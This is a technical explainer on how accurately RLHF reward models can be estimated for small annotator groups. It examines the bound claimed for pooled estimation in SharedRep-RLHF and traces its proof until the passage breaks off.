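# Reward-model error for small annotator groups: when pooling data across groups reduces it

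## Annotator groups, comparisons and uncertainty in a reward model

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those that people like better. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting a chatbot's behaviour to human judgement. They start with a language model already trained on example answers. Annotators pick the better of two responses it gives to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to many of these picks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy in this role, so that its responses earn high reward while the model stays fairly close to its starting point.

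A comparison is a judgement that one of two responses is better. A dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons may include only a few hundred from people of a particular religion or ethnicity. If those people share preferences that differ from everyone else's, a reward model can be accurate for the population as a whole but little better than chance for them. Statisticians usually deal with a small sample by borrowing information from larger, related ones. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) claim that if groups share some underlying directions of preference, the uncertainty about a small group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows. How far that can be true depends on what is uncertain about the small group's reward.

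### From comparisons to a reward parameter

Rewards are invisible and comparisons are not, so the fit needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y', the probability that an annotator prefers y is

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

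Most of the theory also assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features. A feature map φ turns the prompt and response into d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩. The vector θ of d weights is the reward parameter. Mukherjee and colleagues usually take φ from the last internal layer of the language model, which they freeze. The assumption is a simplification, but practitioners sometimes work this way and train only the final layer, as Ramesh, Hu and colleagues note in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*.

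With a linear reward, a comparison enters the fit only through a feature difference δ, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

−(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(⟨θ, δᵢ⟩).

Here N is the number of comparisons in the whole dataset. Fitting a group u alone means averaging over only its own N_u comparisons. The function is convex, so a standard optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

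### Where the data are thin

How precisely θ can be estimated from the comparisons depends on how the paired responses differed. The design matrix summarizes this as the average outer product of the feature differences, Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ, and Σ_u is the same average over group u's comparisons alone. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣ_u v is the average squared size of the feature differences along v. It is large if the group's annotators often saw responses that differed along v, and zero if they never did. The pooled matrix Σ is the average of the groups' matrices, each weighted by N_u/N, so a direction can be well represented in Σ but almost absent from a small group's Σ_u.

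These matrices matter because they affect the curvature of the loss. A comparison whose outcome has probability p contributes p(1 − p)δδᵀ to that curvature. In directions where the curvature is low, a wide range of parameter values fits the choices almost equally well.

A confidence set puts a boundary around the plausible values. It is a region, computed from the data, that contains the true parameter with a stated probability: if researchers collected many datasets in the same way and computed a 95 per cent set from each, at least 95 per cent of the sets would contain the truth. For a group's estimate θ̂_u, the set in this literature consists of all θ with

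(θ − θ̂_u)ᵀ(Σ_u + λI)(θ − θ̂_u) ≤ R².

The radius R depends on the number of comparisons, d and the confidence level. The small positive number λ keeps the set finite in directions where the group has no data. The set is an ellipsoid. Its half-width along a principal axis is R/√(s + λ), where s is the eigenvalue of Σ_u for that axis, so the set is wider in directions where the group has less data.

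Suppose the reward has two features, length and formality, and a group's annotators mostly saw pairs that differed in length. Let s be 1 for length and 0.01 for formality, let R be 0.2, and ignore λ. If both weights are estimated at 0.5, the length weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the formality weight between −1.5 and 2.5. If two responses are one unit apart in length, the group prefers the longer one with probability between 0.57 and 0.67. If they are instead one unit apart in formality, the probability of preferring the more formal one could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.92, so the comparisons are not enough to tell whether the group likes or dislikes formality. More generally, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that when N_u is small, the data control the error only in the few directions that Σ_u covers.

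### Why groups get rewards of their own

A single reward for everybody would avoid the shortage of data in small groups, but it would average over disagreement. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the loss of a single reward model is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal the average of the groups' own, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. For example, if 90 per cent of the comparisons between two responses come from people who choose the first with probability 0.8, and 10 per cent from people who choose it with probability 0.2, the average is 0.74. The single model then scores the first response about 1.05 units of reward higher than the second, while the minority's own reward scores it about 1.39 lower. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.74 more precise.

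Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They trained one reward model on mixtures of the two groups' data and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
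| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs by the time the majority outnumbers it two to one. At that ratio, the reward model already predicts the minority's preferences slightly worse than chance, and raising the ratio to ten to one lowers accuracy by only another seven points. The annotators were simulated and the two groups had very different preferences, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating its size among real people.

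Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, a mixture of the groups does not in general follow it. They work mainly with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and argue that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. With unlimited data, a single model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. That ranking depends on which alternatives the developers sampled. In one of their examples, with two equally large groups, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two.

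MaxMin-RLHF is the best-known attempt to avoid using a single reward model. It first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each one to the group whose current reward model best explains that person's comparisons, refitting each group's model on its members' comparisons, and repeating. The sorting is unnecessary when the groups are known in advance. At each step of policy training, the algorithm computes the average reward of the current policy's responses under each group's reward model, subtracts a penalty for drift from the starting model, and updates the policy to improve the score of the lowest-scoring group.

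Shirali and colleagues object to combining groups by taking the minimum of their rewards. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) rank responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. The minimum does not, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant free in each group's rewards. Adding 5 to every reward of a single group changes no predicted choice, but it can change which group looks worst off. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward across groups, but they also show that nobody can learn this average from anonymous comparisons. Their alternative therefore needs information about annotators as well, and the problem of estimating the groups' rewards remains.

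Separate fits may gain little with real people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated responses two years earlier and had each of them talk to four models blind. One model was trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Another added a learned component for each individual, built from a shared set of vectors. Both beat a generic model, but the individual component added only a marginal gain over pooling. This is evidence against assuming that pooling always does much harm when people disagree. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because an average over 530 people can stay high while a handful of them do badly. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a pooled model may pick up some differences between people indirectly, because different people ask different things.

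When groups really do disagree, small samples can be a problem for MaxMin-RLHF. It trains the policy on the group with the lowest estimated reward, which may also be the group with the fewest comparisons. A minority with unusual preferences could well be both. The policy update then relies on the least reliable reward model. When Mukherjee and colleagues reran one of the original experiments with smaller and smaller minorities, the minority's results got worse, and they estimated that it needs a share of about 20 per cent for rough parity. The problem remains without an explicit reward model. Ramesh and colleagues train the policy directly and give more weight to groups with higher loss, but a small group's loss is still estimated from its few comparisons.

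### How many comparisons small groups supply

Many preference datasets cannot be used to fit a reward model by group. For example, Anthropic's HH, an early and widely used dataset, has 169,352 comparisons but no record of which annotator made each one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced an exception, PRISM, which links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger successor, Community Alignment, collected from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

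Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in PRISM, with a median of 19 per annotator, and 233,319 in their own dataset, with a median of 67. Multiplying the number of people in a group by the dataset's median gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons that group supplied.

| Dataset | Group | People | Comparisons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | White | 969 | 18,400 |
| PRISM | Asian | 95 | 1,800 |
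| PRISM | Muslim | 31 | 590 |
| PRISM | Middle Eastern or Arab | 14 | 270 |
| PRISM | Indigenous or First Peoples | 8 | 150 |
| Community Alignment | Immigrants in France | 104 | 7,000 |
| Community Alignment | Black Brazilians | 40 | 2,700 |
| Community Alignment | Indigenous Brazilians | 2 | 130 |

The PRISM figures are too high because the counts of people include some who filled in the survey but never rated a response. A "comparison" in PRISM is also a slightly different unit, one round in which an annotator judged up to four responses. Each round yields up to three pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, but the pairs overlap, so they carry less information than three separate judgements would.

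Community Alignment has more than eight times as many comparisons as PRISM, but its smallest groups are no better sampled. The formulas above treat a group's comparisons as independent draws from one common reward, whereas Kirk and colleagues warn that individuals within the same identity group vary idiosyncratically. A model fitted to 130 comparisons from two people would therefore mostly reflect those two people's preferences rather than the group's.

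Even a large number of comparisons can provide little information about a direction if the responses barely vary along it. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and looked for traditional values and values that stress economic and physical security, both of which many people in their surveys favoured. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of the four responses expressed the value in question. Annotators who see only such sets cannot show a preference for the missing value, and the design matrix for every group contains little information about that direction. Asking a model to write four responses at once, with diverse values, raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent.

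### An example with one small group

In a hypothetical dataset of N = 10,000 comparisons from ten groups, nine groups supply 1,100 comparisons each and the tenth group supplies 100, which is about five people's work at PRISM's median rate. The tenth group has a weight of one hundredth in the pooled design matrix Σ. If the reward has d = 50 features, there are 200 comparisons per reward weight in the whole dataset, 22 in each large group and two in the small one.

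Two comparisons per weight is very little data. Suppose the 100 judgements were coin tosses and the feature differences had no special arrangement. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies a probability of one half that some choice of 50 weights would still reproduce all 100 judgements. For 1,100 coin tosses, the probability is close to zero. So a reward parameter that fits every comparison the small group made may still be far from the group's true one.

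## Fitting each group on its own

The most direct way to give a group its own reward is to fit θ_u using only that group's N_u comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an upper bound on the error of such a fit. Mukherjee and colleagues apply this bound to each group and use it as the benchmark for their joint estimate.

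Write ‖v‖_A for √(vᵀAv), the length of v when the matrix A weights the directions. With probability at least 1 − α, the per-group estimate satisfies

‖θ̂_u − θ_u‖_{Σ_u+λI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/α))/(γ²N_u) + λB_max²).

The right-hand side is the radius R of the group's confidence set. C is an unspecified constant. B_max is an upper limit on the length of the reward parameter. The developers impose this limit on the estimate and assume that the true parameter also satisfies it. γ is the minimum curvature a single comparison can add to the loss, and it depends on how far apart two rewards can be.

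The reward gap between two responses is the difference between their rewards. When λ = 0, the square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in this gap over the pairs that the group judged. So R limits the typical error on pairs like those the group has already seen.

### Deriving the bound

The proof treats the pairs as fixed and the choices as independent draws from the Bradley-Terry model. Let ℓ(θ) be the logistic loss averaged over the group's comparisons, let Δ = θ̂_u − θ_u be the error, and let g be the gradient of ℓ at the true parameter.

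The first step uses the curvature p(1 − p)δᵢδᵢᵀ that a comparison with outcome probability p adds to the loss. If no reward gap can exceed G, then p(1 − p) never falls below

γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)),

which is the least slope of the logistic curve between −G and G. The curvature is therefore at least γΣ_u everywhere inside the norm limit, and the loss rises above its tangent at θ_u by at least a quadratic:

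ℓ(θ̂_u) ≥ ℓ(θ_u) + ⟨g, Δ⟩ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_{Σ_u}.

Second, the estimate minimises the loss, so ℓ(θ̂_u) ≤ ℓ(θ_u). Combined with the first step, this gives (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_{Σ_u} ≤ −⟨g, Δ⟩. The argument does not need the gradient to be zero at θ̂_u, so it also holds when the estimate is at the norm limit.

Next, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the noise from the error:

−⟨g, Δ⟩ ≤ ‖g‖_{(Σ_u+λI)⁻¹} · ‖Δ‖_{Σ_u+λI}.

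The λ makes the inverse exist even if the group has no data in some direction. To get the same norm on both sides, add (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² to each. Two vectors of length at most B_max are at most 2B_max apart, so the added term is at most 2γλB_max². Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

‖Δ‖_{Σ_u+λI} ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖_{(Σ_u+λI)⁻¹} + 2B_max√λ.

We still need to bound the size of g. Let zᵢ be the features of the first response in a pair minus those of the second. Let Vᵢ be the annotator's choice (1 for the first response, 0 for the second) minus the true probability of choosing the first. Then g = −(1/N_u) Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ. The Vᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance at most 1/4, so they partly cancel, and the expected value of ‖g‖² in the norm above is at most d/(4N_u). The factor d appears because each of the d directions adds noise. By a standard tail inequality, ‖g‖² is at most a constant times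 (d + log(1/α))/N_u with probability at least 1 − α. Substituting this into the previous line gives the bound.

### What the bound implies for 100 comparisons

In the running example, d/N_u is 50/100 = 0.5 for the small group and 50/1,100, about 0.045, for a large one. Because of the square root, the small group's radius is about 3.3 times as large. Halving a radius takes four times as many comparisons. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases the radius only slightly, because log(1/α) rises from 3.0 to 6.9, which is small relative to d = 50.

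The bound gives only a rate because C is unspecified, but keeping the constants in the derivation produces numbers. With reward gaps of at most 2, λ = 0 and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is about 8.5 for the small group and 2.6 for a large one. The true and estimated gaps both lie between −2 and 2, so they can't differ by more than 4, and the bound for the small group adds no information. The bound for a large group is informative but loose, since the classical large-sample approximation gives a typical error between 0.43 and 0.66.

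The λ terms cannot make up for missing data. Zhu and colleagues allow λ = 0 when Σ_u is invertible, and otherwise suggest a λ that makes the two terms under the square root equal. In a direction where the group has no comparisons, the half-width of the set is R/√λ, which is at least 2B_max by the derivation. Any two parameters within the norm limit are at most 2B_max apart, so the set excludes nothing in that direction beyond what the norm limit already excludes.

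The effective number of dimensions is sometimes smaller than d. The proof would also work with the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ_u in place of d, and this sum barely counts directions where s is far below λ. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If they are right, 50 features might behave like fewer.

The same paper extends the bound in two ways that matter for real datasets. If annotators rank several responses at once and the developers split each ranking into pairs, the bound keeps its form, but N_u counts rankings, not pairs. If the developers train the whole network instead of only its last layer, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters, and the corresponding bound has an extra term that does not shrink as the group supplies more comparisons.

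Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, show that a better estimator could not get much more out of the same comparisons. They study Bradley-Terry choices between options whose utility is linear in known features, with a list of pairs fixed in advance. Once the number of comparisons passes a threshold, the worst-case expected squared distance between any estimate and the true parameter is at least a constant times tr(Σ_u⁻¹)/N_u. The trace is the sum of 1/s over the eigenvalues s of the design matrix. In the earlier example, with s = 1 for length and 0.01 for formality, the trace is 1 + 100, so formality accounts for about 99 per cent of the unavoidable error.

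Li and Xu also give an example with two features and two questions that probe perpendicular directions. If annotators answer the first question once and the second N − 1 times, the lower bound on the worse of the two errors stays constant as N grows.

### Strong preferences make the bound much worse

γ is at most 0.25, its value when every choice is a coin toss, and it falls almost exponentially as reward gaps grow. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for the same radius, relative to a largest gap of 2.

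| Largest reward gap | Probability of choosing the better response | γ | Relative number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | about 250 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | about 5.3 million |

This is because near-certain choices carry little information about the size of the gap. An annotator will almost always pick the same response whether the gap is 8 or 10.

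The published lemma also understates the problem. If no feature vector is longer than L, the difference between two of them can be as long as 2L, so reward gaps can reach 2LB_max. The proof uses this value, but the lemma is stated with LB_max, and Mukherjee and colleagues repeat that version. With LB_max = 5, the printed formula gives γ = 0.0066, while the proof supports only 0.000045. The dependence on N_u doesn't change, but the printed formula can't be used to compute a radius. Choosing a generous norm limit to be safe also makes γ much smaller, and therefore the radius much larger.

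Much of the bound's size comes from its proof, which treats every comparison as if it were the most one-sided one the norm limit allows, but real datasets usually include near-ties. Suppose the reward gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. About 8 per cent of the gaps then lie between −1 and 1, and the average slope, p(1 − p), is about 0.04, more than 800 times the slope at a gap of 10.

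Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, turn this observation into a theorem. They assume normally distributed feature differences, scaled to have unit variance in every direction, and no norm limit. Let S be the length of the true reward parameter, or e if that is larger. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that if

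N_u ≥ c₁S(d + t),

then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the estimate exists and its excess loss is at most c₂(d + t)/N_u. Excess loss is the expected logistic loss on new comparisons minus that of the true parameter. Strong preferences now raise the required number of comparisons only in proportion to S, and above that number they do not affect the rate at all. An earlier bound by Ostrovskii and Bach for the same kind of features grew with S³.

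The same analysis gives separate error bounds for the direction of θ_u, which represents what a group likes, and its length, which represents how strongly the group likes it. The error in direction is at most of order √((d + t)/(S·N_u)), so it gets smaller as preferences get stronger. The error in length is at most of order √(S³(d + t)/N_u), which gets larger as preferences get stronger. This is a problem for MaxMin-RLHF, which compares the sizes of different groups' rewards.

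It is unclear how far these results carry over to language-model features. Chardon and colleagues extend them, with an extra factor of log⁴(S), to other distributions that have light tails and enough near-ties, provided that the near-ties vary in every other direction. Without such conditions, the dependence on S can actually be exponential. Suppose every feature difference is +1 or −1 at random and the reward depends on only one feature, with weight 10. Every reward gap then has size 10, so there are no near-ties and each comparison contributes the minimal 0.000045. Something similar could happen if developers mostly asked a group to compare good answers with obviously bad ones.

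A group's choices may also fail to follow the Bradley-Terry model, because its members differ from one another. For that case, Chardon and colleagues replace t with S·t in both the sample-size condition and the excess loss, again up to powers of log S, and leave the part that depends on d unchanged. There may then be no true reward parameter to recover, and the fit converges to the parameter that best predicts the group's choices.

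Li and Xu make no assumptions about how the features are distributed. The third derivative of the logistic loss is never larger in absolute value than the second, so the curvature of a comparison changes by at most a factor of e when its reward gap changes by 1. If the estimated gaps stay close to the true ones, the curvature at the true parameter approximates the curvature at the estimate well, and they don't need to use the minimum curvature over all parameters within the norm limit. They use this to show that the estimate exists with high probability, even without a norm limit, once the number of comparisons exceeds a threshold that depends on the list of pairs. They then split the error of the estimate into a noise term, a smaller systematic bias and a remainder. Their conditions still depend on the largest true gap among the listed pairs, so very one-sided questions remain a problem.

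### When no finite estimate exists

Both analyses have to establish that an estimate exists, because without a norm limit it may not. Suppose some vector v satisfies ⟨v, δᵢ⟩ > 0 for every comparison in the group. A reward parameter equal to v would then rank every judged pair as the annotators did. Scaling v up always pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 1 and lowers the loss, so no finite parameter minimises the loss. Statisticians call such data separated, because all the δᵢ lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. An optimiser run on separated data keeps increasing the weights until it meets its stopping rule, so the size of the weights it returns depends on that rule.

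Li and Xu point out that separation can occur even when the design matrix Σ_u is invertible. Separation depends on what the annotators chose, and Σ_u reflects only which pairs they saw.

Cover's count, the source of the figure of one half for the small group, gives the chance of separation when the choices are coin tosses. For N_u comparisons in d dimensions it is

(1/2^(N_u−1)) · Σ C(N_u − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

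where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N_u − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N_u = 100 and d = 50, it is the probability of at most 49 heads in 99 tosses, which is exactly one half by symmetry. The change around that point is abrupt: the probability is about 99 per cent for 80 comparisons and 3 per cent for 120.

Separation is least likely when the choices are coin tosses. Chardon and colleagues cite a result by Wagner and Welzl which implies that the formula gives the minimum probability of separation for any independent comparisons with continuously distributed features. The small group's estimate therefore fails to exist at least half the time. Real preferences make failure more likely because they push the chosen responses towards the same side. With normally distributed features, the number of comparisons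 needed to avoid separation grows roughly as S·d. If N_u is well above S but well below S·d, annotators usually make some choices against the group's true reward parameter, so it does not separate the data, but another vector usually does because there are d dimensions in which to adjust it.

The running example also uses a smaller d than is typical, since the last layer of a modern language model typically has thousands of features. If the group has fewer comparisons than features, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, then the equations ⟨v, δᵢ⟩ = 1 always have a solution, so the data are separated whatever the annotators chose. With 4,096 features and no reduction in dimension, this would apply to the estimated 1,800 comparisons from PRISM's Asian participants as well as to its smallest groups.

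### Norm limits, penalties and their bias

Several methods force the estimate to be finite. A norm limit caps the parameter's length at B_max. A ridge penalty discourages large weights by adding (κ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss. Firth's correction adds a term that favours parameters under which the comparisons would be informative, and the estimate stays finite even when the data are separated.

Suppose formality is the only feature, a group's true weight on it is 1.5, and the group judges ten pairs whose responses are one unit apart in formality. The more formal response wins each time with probability 0.82, so it wins all ten with probability 0.13. When that happens, the data are separated, and the remedies give very different estimates of the weight.

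| Remedy | Estimated weight | Predicted probability of the formal response |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit of 2 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| Norm limit of 5 | 5.00 | 0.993 |
| Ridge, κ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.837 |
| Ridge, κ = 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
| Ridge, κ = 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| Firth's correction | 3.04 | 0.955 |

All of them indicate that the group likes formality, but the estimated strength of that preference depends almost entirely on the setting the developer chose. Li and Xu make the same point more generally. Under separation, the size of the estimate in the direction that would otherwise run to infinity depends mainly on the strength of the regulariser. The bound of Zhu and colleagues still holds for an estimate at the norm limit, but only if the true parameter is within that limit. If it is outside, no amount of data removes the resulting bias.

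Estimates that exist without any remedy are biased too. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, review earlier findings of bias in small samples and report that the usual small-sample corrections do not give valid p-values when the number of features is comparable to the number of observations. When preferences are strong, the unpenalised fit tends to predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

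Ridge instead shrinks the weights toward zero, most strongly where the group has the least data. To a first approximation, the average estimate along each axis of the curvature is the true weight multiplied by h/(h + κ), where h is the curvature along that axis. In the earlier example, suppose the true weights for length and formality are both 0.5. If preferences are weak enough for p(1 − p) to be close to 0.25, then h is about 0.25 for length and 0.0025 for formality. A penalty of κ = 0.01 then shrinks the average estimate to 0.48 for length and 0.10 for formality.

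The bias can still be worth accepting. With 100 comparisons, the standard deviation of the formality estimate would be about 2 without the penalty, which is four times the weight itself, and about 0.4 with it, so the penalty makes the total error much smaller. But the reward model would typically score formal and informal responses almost the same, even though the group cares as much about formality as about length.

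## The joint estimate and the bound claimed for it

A ridge penalty stabilises a small group's estimate by pulling it towards zero, although nobody expects the group's true weights to be zero. Comparisons from other groups might supply a better guess than zero. SharedRep-RLHF, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, fits the rewards of all groups at once and assumes that each group's reward is a combination of the same few components.

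### Shared directions and group weights

The ingredients are K vectors called the shared directions. Each has d entries, one per feature, and together they form the columns of a matrix B. The reward parameter of group u is

θ_u = B w_u,

where w_u contains the group's K weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. No column is longer than B_max. Because θ_u is a weighted average of the columns, it can't be longer than B_max either.

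Mukherjee and colleagues suggest thinking of the columns as human traits, and they expect K to be much smaller than d. Groups would then have similar weights on the traits they share and different weights on the traits that distinguish them. The idea comes from research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards.

Suppose the features are length and formality and K = 2. One column is (−1, 0), which favours short responses. The other is (0.5, 1), which favours formal and slightly longer ones. A group with weights 0.8 and 0.2 has the reward parameter (−0.7, 0.2), and a group with weights 0.3 and 0.7 has (0.05, 0.7). Every group's parameter lies on the line segment between the two columns, so once the columns are known, one number is enough to specify it. With K = 3, the parameter lies in a triangle, and specifying it takes two numbers.

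The restriction can also be wrong. The model in this example cannot represent a group that dislikes formality, because neither column has a negative entry for it. If a real group does dislike formality, the model will misrepresent that group no matter how many comparisons the group supplies, unless the fit finds different columns.

K determines how much the groups share. With K = 1, every group has the same reward, which is complete pooling. If K is at least the number of groups, each group can have its own column, and the joint fit gives the same rewards as fitting each group separately under the same norm limit. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe MaxMin-RLHF as the special case in which groups have no traits in common. The model restricts differences between groups only when K is smaller than the number of groups.

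In the AAAI-26 version of the paper, Mukherjee and colleagues also address the free constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves in each group's rewards. They argue that linear rewards restrict the model enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. This is true, but it sets the constant by convention rather than evidence. Adding a fixed vector c to the features of every response leaves the feature differences, and therefore the estimates, unchanged. But it adds ⟨c, θ_u⟩ to all of group u's rewards, and that amount differs between groups, so comparisons between groups still depend on the choice of c.

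### Fitting all groups together

Let u(i) be the group that made comparison i. The joint estimate consists of the matrix B̂ and the weights ŵ_u that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(⟨B w_{u(i)}, δᵢ⟩).

The paper's main text omits the minus sign, but the appendix includes it. Every comparison affects the shared directions, but it directly affects only the weights of the group that made it. If the developers don't know which group each annotator belongs to, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest first sorting the annotators with the procedure from MaxMin-RLHF.

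In a neural network, the change is small. MaxMin-RLHF attaches one output neuron per group to the last layer of a frozen language model. SharedRep-RLHF inserts a linear layer with K outputs between that last layer and the group neurons. All groups use this linear layer, and each group's neuron combines the layer's K outputs.

The loss is convex in B if the weights are fixed, and convex in the weights if B is fixed, but not in both together. An optimiser can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, which could not happen when fitting one group alone. The solution also isn't unique. In the example with two columns, moving the ends of the segment further apart and adjusting the weights would leave every group's reward unchanged. The theory is therefore only about the products B̂ŵ_u, which are the estimated reward parameters.

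The running example has ten groups and d = 50. A joint fit with K = 3 therefore has 150 numbers in B and two free weights per group, since the third weight follows from the other two.

| | Separate fits | Joint fit, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to fit in total | 500 | 170 |
| Numbers specific to the small group | 50 | 2 |
| The small group's comparisons per such number | 2 | 50 |

This is why a small group might gain. If the other groups' 9,900 comparisons determined B precisely, the small group's 100 would only have to estimate its position within a triangle, which they can do reasonably well. But this requires the other groups' comparisons to determine all three columns. If only the small group has weight on a particular column, no other group's choices depend on that column, and its 50 entries have to be estimated from the same 100 comparisons as before.

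### The claimed bound

Mukherjee and colleagues claim a much larger gain than this. Their result is Lemma 3.3 in the preprint and Lemma 2 in the AAAI text. With probability at least 1 − α, every group u satisfies

‖B̂ŵ_u − B w_u‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/α))/(γ²N) + λB_max²).

The right-hand side is the per-group bound with N in place of N_u. The group's own number of comparisons doesn't appear in it, so the radius is the same for a group with 1,100 comparisons as for one with 100. The preprint's introduction describes the confidence sets as scaling inversely with the size of the whole dataset. The AAAI version corrects this to scaling inversely with the square root of that size, which matches the formula.

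The norm on the left also changes, using the pooled matrix Σ instead of the group's design matrix Σ_u. If the two matrices agree, the confidence sets can be compared directly. If we also ignore λ and assume the same constant C in both bounds, pooling makes the small group's set √(10,000/100) = 10 times narrower and a large group's about three times narrower. With reward gaps of at most 2, the small group's radius would fall from about 8.5 to 0.85. The group would need 10,000 comparisons of its own to get the same radius without pooling.

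If the matrices differ, the gain from pooling depends on the direction. Suppose only the small group judged pairs that differ in formality. If the eigenvalue for formality is 1 in Σ_u, it is 0.01 in Σ, because the small group supplies one hundredth of the data. Both R and √s are ten times smaller, so the half-width R/√s stays the same. The claimed gain is largest in directions where the small group saw no variation and the other groups saw plenty. In a separate fit, only the norm limit constrains the estimate in such a direction, while the lemma gives a narrow interval. The main advantage of the method, according to Mukherjee and colleagues, is that the estimate is no longer confined to the directions that Σ_u covers.

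The confidence set contains all pairs (B, w) whose product is within the radius of the estimate. For a single group, these products form the same ellipsoid as before, limited to vectors no longer than B_max, because every such vector is the product of some permitted B and w. The assumption of shared directions therefore does not narrow the set by changing its shape, and the whole gain comes from the N in the radius.

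The lemma also covers all groups at once, though a developer could get this coverage from separate confidence sets too. Ten sets built at 99.5 per cent each would all hold with 95 per cent probability, and would be only slightly wider than sets built at 95 per cent. Replacing N_u with N matters a great deal, and both of the paper's theorems about the trained policy rely on it.

### Following the proof

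The proof is in Appendix B of the preprint. It follows the per-group derivation but puts the comparisons of all groups into one sum. Let

Δ_u = B̂ŵ_u − B w_u

be the error for group u. As before, zᵢ is the feature difference of a pair and Vᵢ is the noise in the annotator's choice. The appendix uses the opposite sign for Vᵢ and writes the minimum curvature as 2γ instead of γ, but neither difference affects the argument.

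As in the per-group case, the proof first bounds the reward gaps by 2LB_max, which gives a minimum curvature γ for every comparison. The bound holds because no group's reward parameter is longer than B_max, and this is the only step that uses the assumption that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The printed lemma again has LB_max instead of 2LB_max.

The estimated reward gap for comparison i differs from the true one by ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩. The loss for that comparison has slope −Vᵢ at the true gap and curvature of at least γ. Let ℒ be the joint loss and W the collection of all group weights. Averaging over the N comparisons gives

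ℒ(B̂, Ŵ) ≥ ℒ(B, W) − (1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩ + (γ/2)·(1/N) Σᵢ ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩².

The estimate minimises the loss, so ℒ(B̂, Ŵ) ≤ ℒ(B, W). It would be enough for the estimate to fit the comparisons at least as well as the true parameters do, so a good local minimum would also work here. Combining the two inequalities gives

(γ/2)·(1/N) Σᵢ ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩² ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩.

The argument is correct up to this point. The left-hand side measures the combined squared error of all groups, and the right-hand side measures how closely those errors align with the noise in the annotators' choices.

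### One error vector for every group

In the line just before the inequality numbered (33), Mukherjee and colleagues rewrite the noise term as an inner product with a single error vector:

(1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩ = ⟨(1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ, Δ_u⟩.

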